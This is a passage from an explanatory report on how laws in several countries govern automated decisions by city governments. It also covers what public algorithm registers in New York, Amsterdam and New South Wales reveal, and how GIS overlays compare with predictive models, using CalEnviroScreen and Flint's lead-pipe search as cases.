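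| The same duties, for systems that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

The rule in the last row rewards cities for adopting software early. A city that puts benefit software into service in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change it has until August 2030 to comply. A city that waits until January 2028 has to comply from the first day. Residents of the first city could go more than two and a half years without protections that residents of the second have.

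Article 86 could help the tenant more than the GDPR does, because it covers decisions that an official makes using the system's output. The tenant can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A tenant who asks for an explanation before then can point out that the amendment didn't change Article 86, and the city can reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

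The AI Act requires that someone can oversee the system and intervene, which a supervisor could do by watching results and stopping the software when something looks wrong. It does not prohibit fully automated decisions, although some lawyers read it more strictly. De Bellis, for example, writes in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, a comparison of eleven jurisdictions, that the Act makes them unlawful. Whether software may decide a particular household's case still depends mostly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

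The Act's list includes safety components used in managing road traffic, but under the amendment, software used only to optimise performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not apply to signal timing that only shortens queues, but they would apply to software that could show green to two crossing streams of traffic.

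### Permission with safeguards in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards. The change has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes it as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

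An English council could let software issue a parking charge or refuse a discretionary payment if it has the legal power to make the decision and a lawful basis for using the data. The council must give the resident information about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Equality law and ordinary administrative law still apply, so a council that complies with the data protection rules can still lose in court if its decision was unreasonable.

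The older restriction still applies to decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. These decisions need the person's explicit consent or, for a council, legal authority and a substantial public interest. The word "partly" could matter a great deal in welfare, because the restriction may apply if a council's software reads even one field about a disability when it decides on help with rent.

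Shoosmiths observes that the old rule gave organisations an incentive to involve a person before the decision, because the prohibition then did not apply. That incentive has gone for decisions that do not use sensitive data, so a person might now become involved only after the resident has complained.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the result. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as their health or reliability. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or what they must read. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement. They could use that power to rule out rubber-stamping or to accept minimal review.

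The ICO's current draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), tells organisations to ask whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether a person was meaningfully involved. It advises considering these questions together, since an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. In one of its examples, a hospital system predicts patients' risk and uses the prediction to decide who needs treatment first, which is automated decision-making if there is no meaningful human involvement.

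The hospital example is relevant to cities because assigning someone a place in a queue can be a significant decision even if nobody is refused anything. A council that ranked homeless families for emergency rooms would have to take that possibility seriously. Ranking buildings for routine inspection is less similar to the hospital example, since the software ranks properties and the effect on any one tenant is harder to show.

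The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO must prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which was expected later in the year according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026).

Residents can also object whenever a public authority processes their data for a public task, even if a person made the decision, although few may know of this right. The authority must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Shoosmiths points out that answering such an objection requires a person to review at least why and how the authority makes these decisions, if not the individual result.

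### France's duty to disclose

France also permits automatic administrative decisions, but puts more emphasis on disclosure. An agency that uses an algorithm to make an individual decision must tell the person. On request, it must also explain how far it relied on the algorithm, which criteria the software used and how it weighted them. According to De Bellis, French law also provides for access to the source code. A fully automatic decision is void if the agency left out the notice that it used an algorithm.

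A refused applicant in Lyon can therefore ask how much each criterion counted, a right many residents elsewhere lack. The duty to answer has exceptions, including one for preventing and investigating offences. De Bellis concludes that someone accused of tax fraud would not see the code. A city might argue that the same exception covers software that looks for benefit fraud, although an accused household has an especially strong reason to want an explanation.

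In 2018, France's Constitutional Council also ruled that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. The Council reasoned that an agency must understand its system well enough to explain in detail how the system treated a person. This appears to rule out a benefits model that retrains itself overnight and applies the new version the next morning. A city could still train a model on old cases, test it and freeze its rules before using it, if staff could explain the results.

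Under French law, software may issue the original decision, but an agency cannot let software alone decide an administrative appeal against it. Unlike a British resident's right to human intervention, this guarantee applies to the appeal decision itself, though it takes effect only if the resident appeals.

### Automation where officials have no choice

In Germany, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automatic decision only if a legal provision authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice about the outcome, as when an official "may" grant an exemption. A margin of assessment is room for a judgement that courts will not fully review, such as an examiner's mark for an oral exam. Cities usually apply the procedural law of their state, and most states have similar rules.

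If the law obliges a city to grant a permit to everyone who meets five listed conditions, a legislature can allow software to issue it. If the city may refuse because the permit would harm the character of the street, a person has to decide. This only roughly matches Citron's distinction between rules and standards. A term such as "regular income" may be hard to apply and still leave the authority no discretion in the German sense, because a court can decide for itself what the term means. Section 35a would not necessarily require a person to decide whether someone's income is regular.

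German law protects people with unusual facts in a different way. An authority that automates decisions must consider relevant facts a person reports that the automatic procedure would not have found. But it may skip the usual hearing before an automatic decision, and sometimes the written reasons, so people may learn only from the decision itself that they had something to report. A separate statute on social benefits lets software decide unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A back payment is a good reason, provided the software can detect it.

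Estonia has a related test, based on the facts of a case. According to De Bellis, an authority may issue an automatic order only if software can verify all the conditions for making it. Software can easily check whether someone met a registration deadline, since the date is in a database. It can't verify whether a family has "adequate" heating unless the law defines the word by a temperature and the city has a reliable reading.

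Since July 2022, chapter 6, section 37 of Sweden's Local Government Act has allowed the elected committees that run municipal services to delegate decisions to automated systems. Section 38 lists matters that a committee cannot delegate, including the goals and quality of its services, and decisions about individuals that raise questions of principle or are otherwise of major importance. A committee could automate decisions on routine parking permit applications, but it would itself have to decide a case likely to set a precedent.

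Under the Swedish rule, politicians have to authorise automation openly, and residents know whom to blame for it. The rule's weakness is in identifying important cases, because software can sort applications by type, but a case's importance may only become clear when someone reads the applicant's letter. Residents keep their ordinary rights to be given reasons and to appeal, whether software or an official made the decision.

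### China's check on machine evidence

Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law sets rules for using electronic records of violations as evidence for fines. An agency must first put the recording equipment through a legal and technical review, place it reasonably, mark it clearly and announce its location. The agency must then review each record for accuracy and completeness. If it doesn't, or if the record fails the review, it cannot use the record as evidence for a penalty.

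A driver can look up the record and dispute it, and the agency may not restrict that right. The two reviews also catch different mistakes. A technical review might show that a parking camera's clock runs ten minutes fast, which no one could see in a single photograph. A review of the photographs might show that a van had stopped because a police officer was directing traffic.

Article 41 requires the agency to review the record, but leaves open whether a second program could do it. De Bellis reads Chinese law as forbidding burdensome decisions made by technology without human oversight, and takes Article 41 to involve human verification. On that reading, even a small fine requires some staff time. If a city issues 100,000 camera fines a year and each check takes one minute, the checks take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A city can afford that, but a one-minute check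 can only find mistakes visible in the record.

### American cities

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds cities. The Supreme Court applied it to Denver in 1908, and courts use the *Mathews* test to help decide how much procedure a person should get. A household that already receives rent aid can usually demand notice and a chance to be heard. A household that is only applying has a less certain claim, and a tenant whose building ranks low on an inspection list has almost none. Even a household that already receives aid has no clear constitutional right to have a person make the initial decision.

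Courts can also overturn decisions for being arbitrary. De Bellis cites a New York case about an algorithm that reassessed property values, in which taxes did not fall for owners whose property had lost value. Owners can make this kind of argument without knowing much about the software, because the results are enough to show the problem. The argument works less well for someone who has only their own refusal letter and cannot see how the city treated others.

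New York State's legislature passed the LOADinG Act in 2024. As passed, it barred state agencies from using automated systems without continuing human review to deliver public benefits or for other purposes that materially affected people's rights or welfare. Amendments in early 2025 put the emphasis on disclosure, with an inventory of agencies' AI systems and public information about the tools they use in employment decisions. The law does not cover local governments, so a tenant in Buffalo cannot use it against the city. New York City has its own reporting laws.

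Some smaller cities are considering rules about particular uses. Councillors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions (Cortez, 2026, *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*). It had no legal force when Cortez reported on it on 12 November. A ban on particular uses is easier for residents to understand than a test of meaningful involvement, but Somerville would still face the question from SCHUFA of whether a decision counts as automated if a housing officer nearly always follows a score.

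North Adams, at the other end of the state, is considering a broader chapter of its city code on AI and fairness. Its council president, Ashley Shade, drew on ordinances from several places but told a committee that nothing quite like the proposal existed elsewhere in the country, according to iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems*. Councils can also start from the AI Now Institute's advocacy guide, *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies*, which calls for clear and timely instructions on appealing to a human reviewer and a way to correct inaccurate information. A tenant whose income is recorded wrongly needs both, because a reviewer who sees only the wrong figure will probably reach the same result.

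### Which decisions each rule reserves

None of these rules clearly requires a person to choose which buildings a city inspects. They mostly apply later, when the city fines an owner or refuses a tenant money, and several require a human decision only if someone objects.

| Rule | Decisions or tasks reserved for a person |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a law, contract or explicit consent permits full automation; a person must still be available to review permitted ones |
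| EU AI Act | Oversight of listed high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027; not necessarily each decision |
| UK data protection law | Significant decisions that use special category data, with exceptions; for other significant decisions, intervention when the resident asks |
| France | Administrative appeals; original decisions if the algorithm can change its own rules without the agency's control |
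| Germany, section 35a | Decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment, and any that no legal provision allows software to make |
| Sweden, chapter 6, sections 37 and 38 | Individual decisions of principle or major importance, and matters such as the goals of a service |
| China, Article 41 | Review of recorded violations before a penalty, on De Bellis's reading |
| US due process | No fixed class of decisions; a hearing where the Constitution requires one |
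| New York State's LOADinG Act | No city decisions, because it covers state agencies |
| Somerville's draft ordinance | Housing decisions and the writing of police reports, if the council adopts it |

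## What public registers of city algorithms show

Residents can hardly use a law on automated decisions if they don't know which decisions their city has automated. Some governments therefore publish an algorithm register, which lists the algorithms they use and the purpose, data and responsible office for each. According to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026), New York is one of the few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use. Its list grew from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022 to 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025.

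Most of the recent growth seems to come from newly adopted tools. The list has grown from 55 tools in 2024 to 86, and agencies first used 28 of the 86 during 2025. But some of the additions are older tools that an agency had never reported. The Comptroller's office, for example, joined the list for 2025 with a Google Translate feature that it has used since 2014.

### How New York's agencies divide the work

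The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation publishes each tool's autonomy level without adding up the levels, but a count gives these totals:

| Autonomy level | Tools | What the tools do |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 40 | Risk scores, forecasts, facial recognition leads, writing and design software |
| Supervised | 23 | Gene sequencing (13 tools), teacher ratings, vehicle noise and others |
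| Monitored | 11 | Captions and transcripts (3), traffic signals, school places, homelessness prevention and others |
| Fully autonomous | 12 | Captions and transcripts (5), chatbots (3), translation (2), flood detection, school admission forecasts |

Of the 86 tools, 63 are supposed to have no effect until an employee acts. Many of the 63 have little to do with decisions about residents, so the count does not show that people make most of those decisions. The 13 sequencing programs, for example, help the public health laboratory piece together the genes of viruses and bacteria. Another of the 63 is Google Gemini, which one department used once, to make an app icon. Agencies described the purpose of 38 tools as presenting information and of only 13 as allocating resources.

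Two of the 11 monitored tools, the Homebase questionnaire and the school match, directly determine what a resident receives. The matching software first sends every child's application to the family's first choice. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority, which depends on factors such as lottery number, and rejects the rest. The software then sends each rejected child's application to the family's next choice. A child with a provisional seat can lose it to a later applicant with higher priority. The process ends when every child has a place or has run out of choices.

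The other monitored tools have less direct effects. They include a chatbot for the school system's computer help desk, software that recommends vaccinations, and cameras that alert staff when someone enters a restricted area.

None of the 12 fully autonomous tools issues a decision about a resident, according to the agencies' descriptions, but some could still change what residents do. One tool shows pupils choosing high schools whether their chance of an offer is high, medium or low. A pupil who sees "low" may never apply. Another, the MyCity chatbot, answered questions about permits and licences until the city shut it down in February 2026. A shop owner who relied on a wrong answer could have broken a rule without any official making a decision.

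Departments also apply the levels less consistently than the table suggests. The youth department calls automatic captions in Adobe's Premiere Pro "informative", while the Mayor's Office calls them "monitored". The Fire Department uses "informative" for cameras that detect smoke and email staff. The environmental department labels its flood detection software "fully autonomous", although staff use the results as only one of several signs of flooding.

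A tool with a low autonomy level can also be used where the stakes are high. When someone on Medicaid wins money in an injury lawsuit, the programme can claim back the cost of treating that injury. New York uses a model to mark each of the person's medical visits as related or unrelated to the injury. The Department of Social Services calls this tool "informative" because an employee checks the results before notifying anyone. The register entry describes the check as "current practice", which is weaker than a legal duty to keep doing it.

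The city's list doesn't show how often staff change a tool's result, so a reader can't tell how much work people do. Only the help desk chatbot's entry gives similar figures. The chatbot receives about 1,500 calls and 300 online queries a day and completes around 30% of the calls and 10% of the queries by itself, which leaves people to handle roughly 1,320 of the 1,800 requests. The list has no such figures for Homebase overrides or for noise recordings that staff reject, because the city doesn't ask for them. Agencies must report 18 items about each tool, including its purpose, data and vendor, but not its error rate, the number of overrides or the outcome of appeals.

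### The three tests for a listing

New York City lists a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar data analysis, is used in decisions, and affects the public. The online benefits form in the city's guidance fails the first test because it applies preset criteria. A statistical study of which clients do badly fails the second if managers read it but don't use it to make decisions. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down fails the third because it doesn't affect the public.

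Because of the first test, the list can leave out a map that leads to the same decision as a model. Suppose an agency is choosing ten neighbourhoods for a mobile clinic. If it uses a statistical model, it must list the model under the guidance. If an analyst chooses the same ten by laying a map of poverty over a map of existing clinics, the agency probably doesn't have to list anything. Residents of a neighbourhood that wasn't chosen could learn about the method from the list only if the agency had used the model.

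Some ordinary mapping still appears on New York's list. The Civic Engagement Commission reported how it decides which polling places get interpreters. It combines census data with a standard GIS technique that assigns each location to its nearest polling place, then ranks the polling places by the number of voters who need help in each language. The Fire Department reported a tool that lists suitable hospitals by travel time. Other agencies surely make similar maps and don't report them. Because agencies seem to differ on which tools to report, counting the entries can't show whether New York relies more on maps or on models.

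The list also counts similar tools inconsistently. Each gene sequencing program has its own entry, while a single entry covers the use of ChatGPT by four mayoral offices. Three agencies list Zoom captions separately. A rise from 55 to 86 entries is therefore a poor measure of how much more of the city's work is done by software.

### Agencies that report no tools

Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools. That is easy to believe of the Civil Service Commission, but harder to believe of the departments of Buildings, Finance, Sanitation, and Housing Preservation and Development, which also reported none although they inspect, fine or tax large numbers of people.

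The housing department built the Tenant Harassment Risk Model, but the city's register lists it under Social Services, whose outreach staff use the scores. A tenant who looked under the housing department would not find it. According to the entry, outreach staff receive scores only for buildings with at least 11 homes, of which at least half are rent-regulated, so a tenant in a six-unit building can't get a visit on the basis of this score.

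Camera enforcement is the most striking omission. The Department of Transportation runs New York's speed and red-light cameras, but the only tool it reported is the midtown signal system. The Department of Finance, which collects the fines, reported no tools. Omitting the cameras may be correct under the first test, because a camera that measures a car's speed by radar and compares it with a fixed threshold applies a preset rule, as the benefits form does.

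The guidance's example of a speeding system relies on computer vision, and the vehicle noise cameras are on the list. If the speed cameras or their vendors use machine learning to read plates, the cameras would seem to belong on it too. The duty to report them would then depend on a component that doesn't affect a driver's fine. The guidance also treats statistical regression as data analysis, so Finance should probably report any regression model it uses to value homes for property tax.

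### From a task force to an oversight office

New York first tried a task force, which it set up in 2018 to recommend how agencies should handle automated decisions. The task force reported in November 2019, but the city never gave it a full list of the systems agencies were using. Some members complained publicly that they could not make useful recommendations about systems they knew nothing about. Outside researchers published their own critical report.

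Local Law 35, from the winter of 2021–22, addressed that complaint by requiring a list every year. The city held four public sessions in Queens libraries in the summer of 2025, with 10 to 30 people at each, and then required agencies to report the autonomy levels and more detail about data and vendors.

Listing a tool in a public register does not ensure that anyone checks it. In November 2025 the New York City Council passed the GUARD Act, a package of three bills. In its announcement, the council criticised the city's existing AI guidance because agencies were free to ignore it. One bill creates an Office of Algorithmic Data Accountability to audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints from the public. Another sets mandatory standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. The third requires the office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed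 before an agency starts using it.

The council expected the new office to take over the work under Local Law 35. That had not happened by the March 2026 inventory, which the Office of Technology & Innovation still managed under a 2022 executive order. The new office does not appear in the inventory. If the office does what the act requires, residents will be able to complain to it about a tool, but they would still need an ordinary appeal to change the result in their own case, unless the agency agrees to reconsider.

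### Registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and the Netherlands

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in September 2020, each listing only a few systems. Helsinki began mainly with chatbots and a library system. Amsterdam's first entries focused more on enforcement and included parking control and a model that helped staff prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals. Both cities explained in plain language what data each system used, what risks it carried and how people oversaw it. They also named a contact and invited feedback.

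A named contact is more useful to someone with a complaint than most of what New York publishes. New York lists the department and vendor for each tool but doesn't require agencies to name a contact. Its advantage is breadth, because every participating agency has to file a return even if it has no tools to report. Readers can therefore see which agencies claim to use none. If a register covers only a few chosen systems, readers can't tell whether a missing system doesn't exist or hasn't been entered yet.

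The Dutch national register, which opened in December 2022, covers cities as well as ministries and other public bodies. It includes algorithms that seriously affect people even if they are not AI. A fixed rule that decides who gets a benefit could appear in it, although New York's first test would exclude that rule. Entries also have a field for human intervention. But public bodies could choose whether to file when the register opened, and even some cities' parking scan cars have been missing from it. Such gaps limit the usefulness of the broad definition.

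### What councils in New South Wales reported

For *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) mapped the systems used by the state government and 128 local councils of New South Wales, Australia, by asking for the information directly, with funding from the state's Ombudsman. The researchers counted any system that makes or assists decisions affecting people, whether or not it uses AI, but left out the simplest automation and purely internal processes.

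They had a good reason to include fixed rules. The state's revenue agency had automated orders that take unpaid debts from people's bank accounts. It issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, which caused hardship among people on low incomes. The Ombudsman obtained legal advice that the system had been unlawful for about three years because no authorised person had gone through the reasoning needed to issue an order. The system did not require advanced AI, so a register that used New York's first test could have missed it.

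Only 35 of the 128 councils answered the survey. Of these, 21 reported no systems and the other 14 reported 77 systems in total, 53 of them already in use. Five metropolitan councils accounted for 46 of the 77, and no rural council reported any. Weatherall and colleagues thought that councils that adopt technology early might have been more likely to answer, so scaling these figures up to all councils would be unwise.

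Councils most often reported fully automated systems that follow fixed rules, while state agencies most often reported tools that guide an official through a decision. Councils mainly used their systems to deliver services and allocate resources, such as taking venue bookings. Enforcement was less common, apart from parking cameras. Judging by New York's list, full automation in cities is mostly captions and chatbots, but that may be because the list leaves out systems that follow fixed rules.

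The researchers also searched council websites, annual reports and purchasing records for terms such as "algorithm" and "automated decision". They found 354 possible uses by councils and rated 150 of them highly relevant, including fairly simple systems such as payment control in a car park. Some were old, or were plans that councils may have dropped.

Across state and local government, the researchers could match only 12% to 18% of the systems that officials described in the survey to something in the public documents. The rest were missing from the search results or unrecognisable in them. The search also found apparent systems that no official had reported. The survey and the search covered different periods and used different definitions, which explains part of the gap. Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt a large enforcement agency's report that it has no systems until someone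 has compared it with the agency's contracts.

### Thirty American cases

Dedyaev compared thirty cases, ten each from the federal, state and municipal levels. Eight of the ten municipal cases were "support", including a chatbot for businesses in Kansas City and a Seattle tool that checks building plans before a human reviewer sees them. The two "control" cases were Stockton's cameras for detecting code violations and an advertising campaign in Wilmington that reminded people about overdue water bills.

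With only ten cases, the result depends heavily on which ones are included and how they are classified. The study's methods section gives no rule for choosing them. The study places facial recognition cameras run by Lakeland's downtown development authority at the state level and counts them as control. It places software for Allegheny County prosecutors at the municipal level and counts it as support, although the software includes facial recognition and helps prepare criminal cases. Moving the Lakeland cameras to the municipal group and counting the prosecutors' software as control would reduce the share of support from eight in ten to seven in eleven. Dedyaev also notes that cities like to publicise their successes. If the cases came from that publicity, cases of helpful chatbots would be easier to find than cases of disputed fines.

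The definition of "control" is a bigger problem for anyone asking where people make the decisions, because it doesn't depend on how much a system does by itself. It covers detecting violations, monitoring behaviour, imposing sanctions and restricting access to services. Chattanooga's software changes traffic lights automatically, so it counts as automated control on New York's scale, but Dedyaev classifies it as support because it aims to make traffic safer and smoother. Wilmington's reminders count as control even though residents were free to ignore them.

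New York's list fits the finding that cities mostly use AI to support services, since it has far more tools for translation and captions than tools that help issue fines. But this doesn't mean that people make most of a city's consequential decisions. Neither the ten municipal cases nor New York's 86 tools include a speed camera, and one camera programme can fine more people in a day than a noise inspector could in a year.

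## Comparisons of maps with predictive models

New York's register leaves out most maps, but a city can rank its neighbourhoods with a map as easily as with a model. The main difference is that staff decide how much each factor counts in a GIS overlay, while a predictive model gets its weights from past cases in which somebody checked the result, such as homes where a crew dug up the pipe. A city that moves from an overlay to a model may get more accurate predictions, but it loses a formula that a clerk could work through with a resident. It also needs trustworthy past results before it can start.

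### How an overlay becomes a ranking

California's CalEnviroScreen ranks about 9,100 census tracts by pollution and by how vulnerable their residents are to it. August, Bangia and colleagues (2026), in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, set out the method:

1. Staff choose 23 indicators, such as ozone, traffic, asthma and poverty, and work out a value for each tract.
2. They turn each value into a percentile, the share of tracts with a lower value.
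3. They average the percentiles within four groups: exposures, environmental effects, sensitive populations and socioeconomic factors.
4. They combine the first two groups into a pollution score, counting environmental effects half as much as exposures, and the other two into a population score.
5. They multiply the two scores and rank the tracts by the result.

Anyone with the data and a spreadsheet could repeat these steps, but staff could reasonably have made different choices at each one. Suppose an invented tract, Northside, scores 90 for pollution and 40 for vulnerability, while another, Southside, scores 62 for both. Adding the scores puts Northside first, by 130 to 124, but multiplying them puts Southside first, by 3,844 to 3,600. California multiplies because studies have found that poverty and poor health amplify the harm from pollution. Those findings are a good reason to let the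 two scores interact, but they don't prove that multiplying them is the right formula.

Percentiles also don't show how extreme a value is. A tract whose air is twice as dirty as any other's gets almost the same percentile as the second-dirtiest tract. California's staff wanted this because they were looking for places with many burdens, not places with a single severe one.

Boundaries can matter as much as weights. If 30 homes with broken heating are in one zone of 100 homes, the zone has a failure rate of 30%. If a boundary splits those 30 homes evenly between two zones of 100, each zone has a rate of 15%, and neither may reach the inspection list. Distance measures cause similar problems. *Beyond Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a wildfire planning model that links census tracts to points on the electricity grid by proximity, and warns that dividing up the population differently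 could change the results. In Gothenburg, school placement software measured distances in a straight line, even across a river.

*Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such choices matter by rebuilding the previous version of California's map with plausible alternatives. The state gives tracts in the top quarter "disadvantaged" status and earmarks money for them. Different health measures and ways of combining the data could change the status of 16.1% of all tracts. The researchers estimated that the status roughly doubled a tract's funding, adding $2.08 billion over four years across 2,007 tracts.

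Some of the choices favoured particular groups. The map measured breathing problems by emergency visits for asthma, which undercounts people who seldom use emergency rooms. Using a survey of chronic lung disease instead would have given the status to more tracts with many foreign-born residents. Adding cancer and kidney disease would have made low birth weight count for less and taken the status away from some tracts with large Black populations. Huynh and colleagues also found that an official could have adjusted the method to favour one political party.

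California has since reduced the problem by accepting tracts that qualified under either of two versions of the map. No one can say which version is correct, because "disadvantage" has no true value to check against. A prediction that a pipe is lead can be checked, although this requires digging.

### Flint's search for lead pipes

In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. Officials failed to treat the water to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into people's tap water for nearly two years. In 2016 the city set out to replace hazardous service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main, but it didn't know which homes had them.

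The city's records were more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and some annotated paper maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared these records with later checks of the pipes. Of 1,489 homes with copper on record, 374 had another material in at least part of the line. Of 84 homes with lead on record, 24 had copper throughout.

Flint started with a map of the old records, made by Martin Kaufman of the University of Michigan-Flint. A small team under Michael McDaniel, a retired general, combined the records with the age of homes and the areas with the worst water. It also prioritised homes with young children or elderly residents, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The first digs found hazardous pipes almost every time, but crews had dug at only about 200 homes, mostly in three neighbourhoods. A model based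 only on these homes would have overestimated the amount of lead elsewhere.

Jacob Abernethy, Eric Schwartz and their colleagues therefore asked for a cheaper way to inspect the pipes. A hydrovac truck loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up, exposing the pipe through a small hole. This cost as little as $250, compared with about $2,500 for a full excavation that found only copper. The researchers sent the trucks to a representative sample of homes and to some others of particular interest.

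The researchers then trained a model on the results, using each home's age, value and location along with the unreliable city records. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A second statistical layer adjusted for differences between voting precincts, pulling estimates for precincts with few digs towards the city average. The combined model gave each home a probability of having hazardous pipes. In tests, it gave a randomly chosen hazardous home a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe one about 94% of the time.

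Under the method, the city would first replace pipes at the homes most likely to have hazardous ones. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that the model influenced replacements less than it influenced hydrovac inspections, because replacements were politically and logistically harder. By September 2017, crews had found a hazardous pipe on 81% of replacement visits. In a simulation where the city followed the method throughout, that share was 98%, and each successful replacement cost about 11% less.

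### A year without the model

At the end of 2017, Flint signed a $5 million contract with the engineering firm AECOM to speed up the work. AECOM did not use the model. Schwartz sent its project manager, Alan Wong, five emails between January and May 2018 and got no answer. Wong later said the firm had received only a heat map, while Schwartz said the researchers had offered scores for every address.

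Mayor Karen Weaver asked AECOM to work in every ward, and later to dig at every house on selected blocks. She also ended hydrovac inspections after crews found that these had missed some lead because the holes were small. By mid-December, crews had inspected 10,531 properties and found hazardous pipes at 1,567.

| Period | How the city chose homes | Homes checked | Share with hazardous pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
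| Pilot, early 2016 | High lead in water, pregnant women, young children | 36 | 92% |
| First phase, autumn 2016 | Similar criteria, plus veterans and elderly residents | 171 | 96% |
| 2017 | Officials' choices, with the model's predictions | 8,833 | 70% |
| 2018, to mid-December | Every ward, later whole blocks | 10,531 | 15% |
| 2019 | The model again | Not given | About 70% |

The 70% for 2017 is lower than the 81% above because it covers all the homes workers inspected that year, not just replacement visits.

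*Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) gives a formula for how the cost of replacing a hazardous pipe depends on the hit rate, the share of digs that find one. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found a safe one. At a hit rate of *r*, a crew makes 1/*r* − 1 unnecessary digs for each hazardous pipe, so the cost per hazardous pipe is $5,000 + $3,000 × (1/*r* − 1). This is about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $22,000 at 15%.

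The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, a group of local pastors and a resident had together sued the city and state in 2016. A 2017 settlement required Flint to replace its lead pipes. When the hit rate fell sharply, NRDC argued in court that the city was neglecting this duty, and Michigan said it would suspend payments for the work. Flint agreed in early 2019 to use the model again. The rate recovered to about 70%, according to *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*, from BlueConduit, the model builders' own company. Flint had replaced nearly 11,000 lead pipes when the programme finished in 2025, according to NRDC's *Flint Finishes Lead Pipe Replacement in Historic Milestone*.

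### How much the model explains

Flint is a natural experiment in that the city dropped the model and then brought it back without planning a test. Huq used it as an example of people choosing worse than a machine, but in 2018 officials were trying to cover the whole city rather than pick the likeliest homes.

According to precinct figures from Webb and colleagues, in the five precincts where AECOM dug most, the model had predicted hazardous pipes at about 19% of the homes that crews went on to excavate, and crews found them at roughly 8%. The model overestimated the rate in these precincts, but it had already identified them as poor places to dig. Crews didn't dig in the precinct with the highest predicted rate, 93%.

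A decent map would probably have prevented many of the digs that found no lead. Old records, construction history and earlier digs all suggested that lead was concentrated in the older centre of the city. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, near the centre, and found lead at 156. In the outlying Second Ward, they dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46.

By 2018, crews had also removed thousands of the pipes that were easiest to find, and the city had fewer hazardous pipes than early estimates suggested. These two facts explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it, given the results in the Fifth Ward and the recovery in 2019.

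The Flint results are therefore strong evidence that a city should dig where lead is likely, but much weaker evidence that machine learning beats a carefully made map. The simple criteria of 2016 had the highest hit rates, though only on the first few homes. To compare the two methods fairly, the city would have had to rank the same unexplored homes with each method and dig at a sample from each list.

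### Why residents wanted every house checked

Weaver recalled residents saying, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." They had good reason to be suspicious, because officials had dismissed their complaints about foul water and now wanted them to accept a computer's estimate that their own pipes were probably safe. Wong thought residents would never trust the estimate.

The objection is also statistically sound. If a city skips 1,000 homes that each have a 5% chance of lead, about 50 families still have lead pipes. A higher hit rate doesn't help these families, because it comes partly from skipping homes like theirs. But digging at a home with a 5% chance before one with a 90% chance usually leaves lead in the ground for longer.

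Flint could have reconciled these aims by promising to check every occupied home eventually and using the model only to set the order. Residents given a date for the dig would then have to rely on the prediction only until that date. The settlement came close to this arrangement. According to NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, it covered all homes with active water accounts, and a public map gave residents information about their pipes.

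### Who reports a fallen tree

Flint's researchers could correct a skewed sample by inspecting pipes underground. The skew in complaints to New York's 311 line is harder to correct, because the number of complaints depends on both how often problems occur and how readily people report them.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to separate how often problems occur from how often residents report them. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the tree exists. The researchers then count further reports of the same tree until the city inspects it, works on it or a fixed period ends. Dividing the number of duplicates by the number of days gives the reporting rate. If people report independently at a steady rate, one divided by that rate gives the average wait for a first report.

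Suppose a neighbourhood's fallen trees lie on the street for a combined 100 days after they are first reported, and people file 50 duplicate reports in that time. That is 0.5 reports per tree per day, so a new fallen tree would wait an average of two days for its first report. With only 10 duplicates, the wait would be ten days. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many trees fell.

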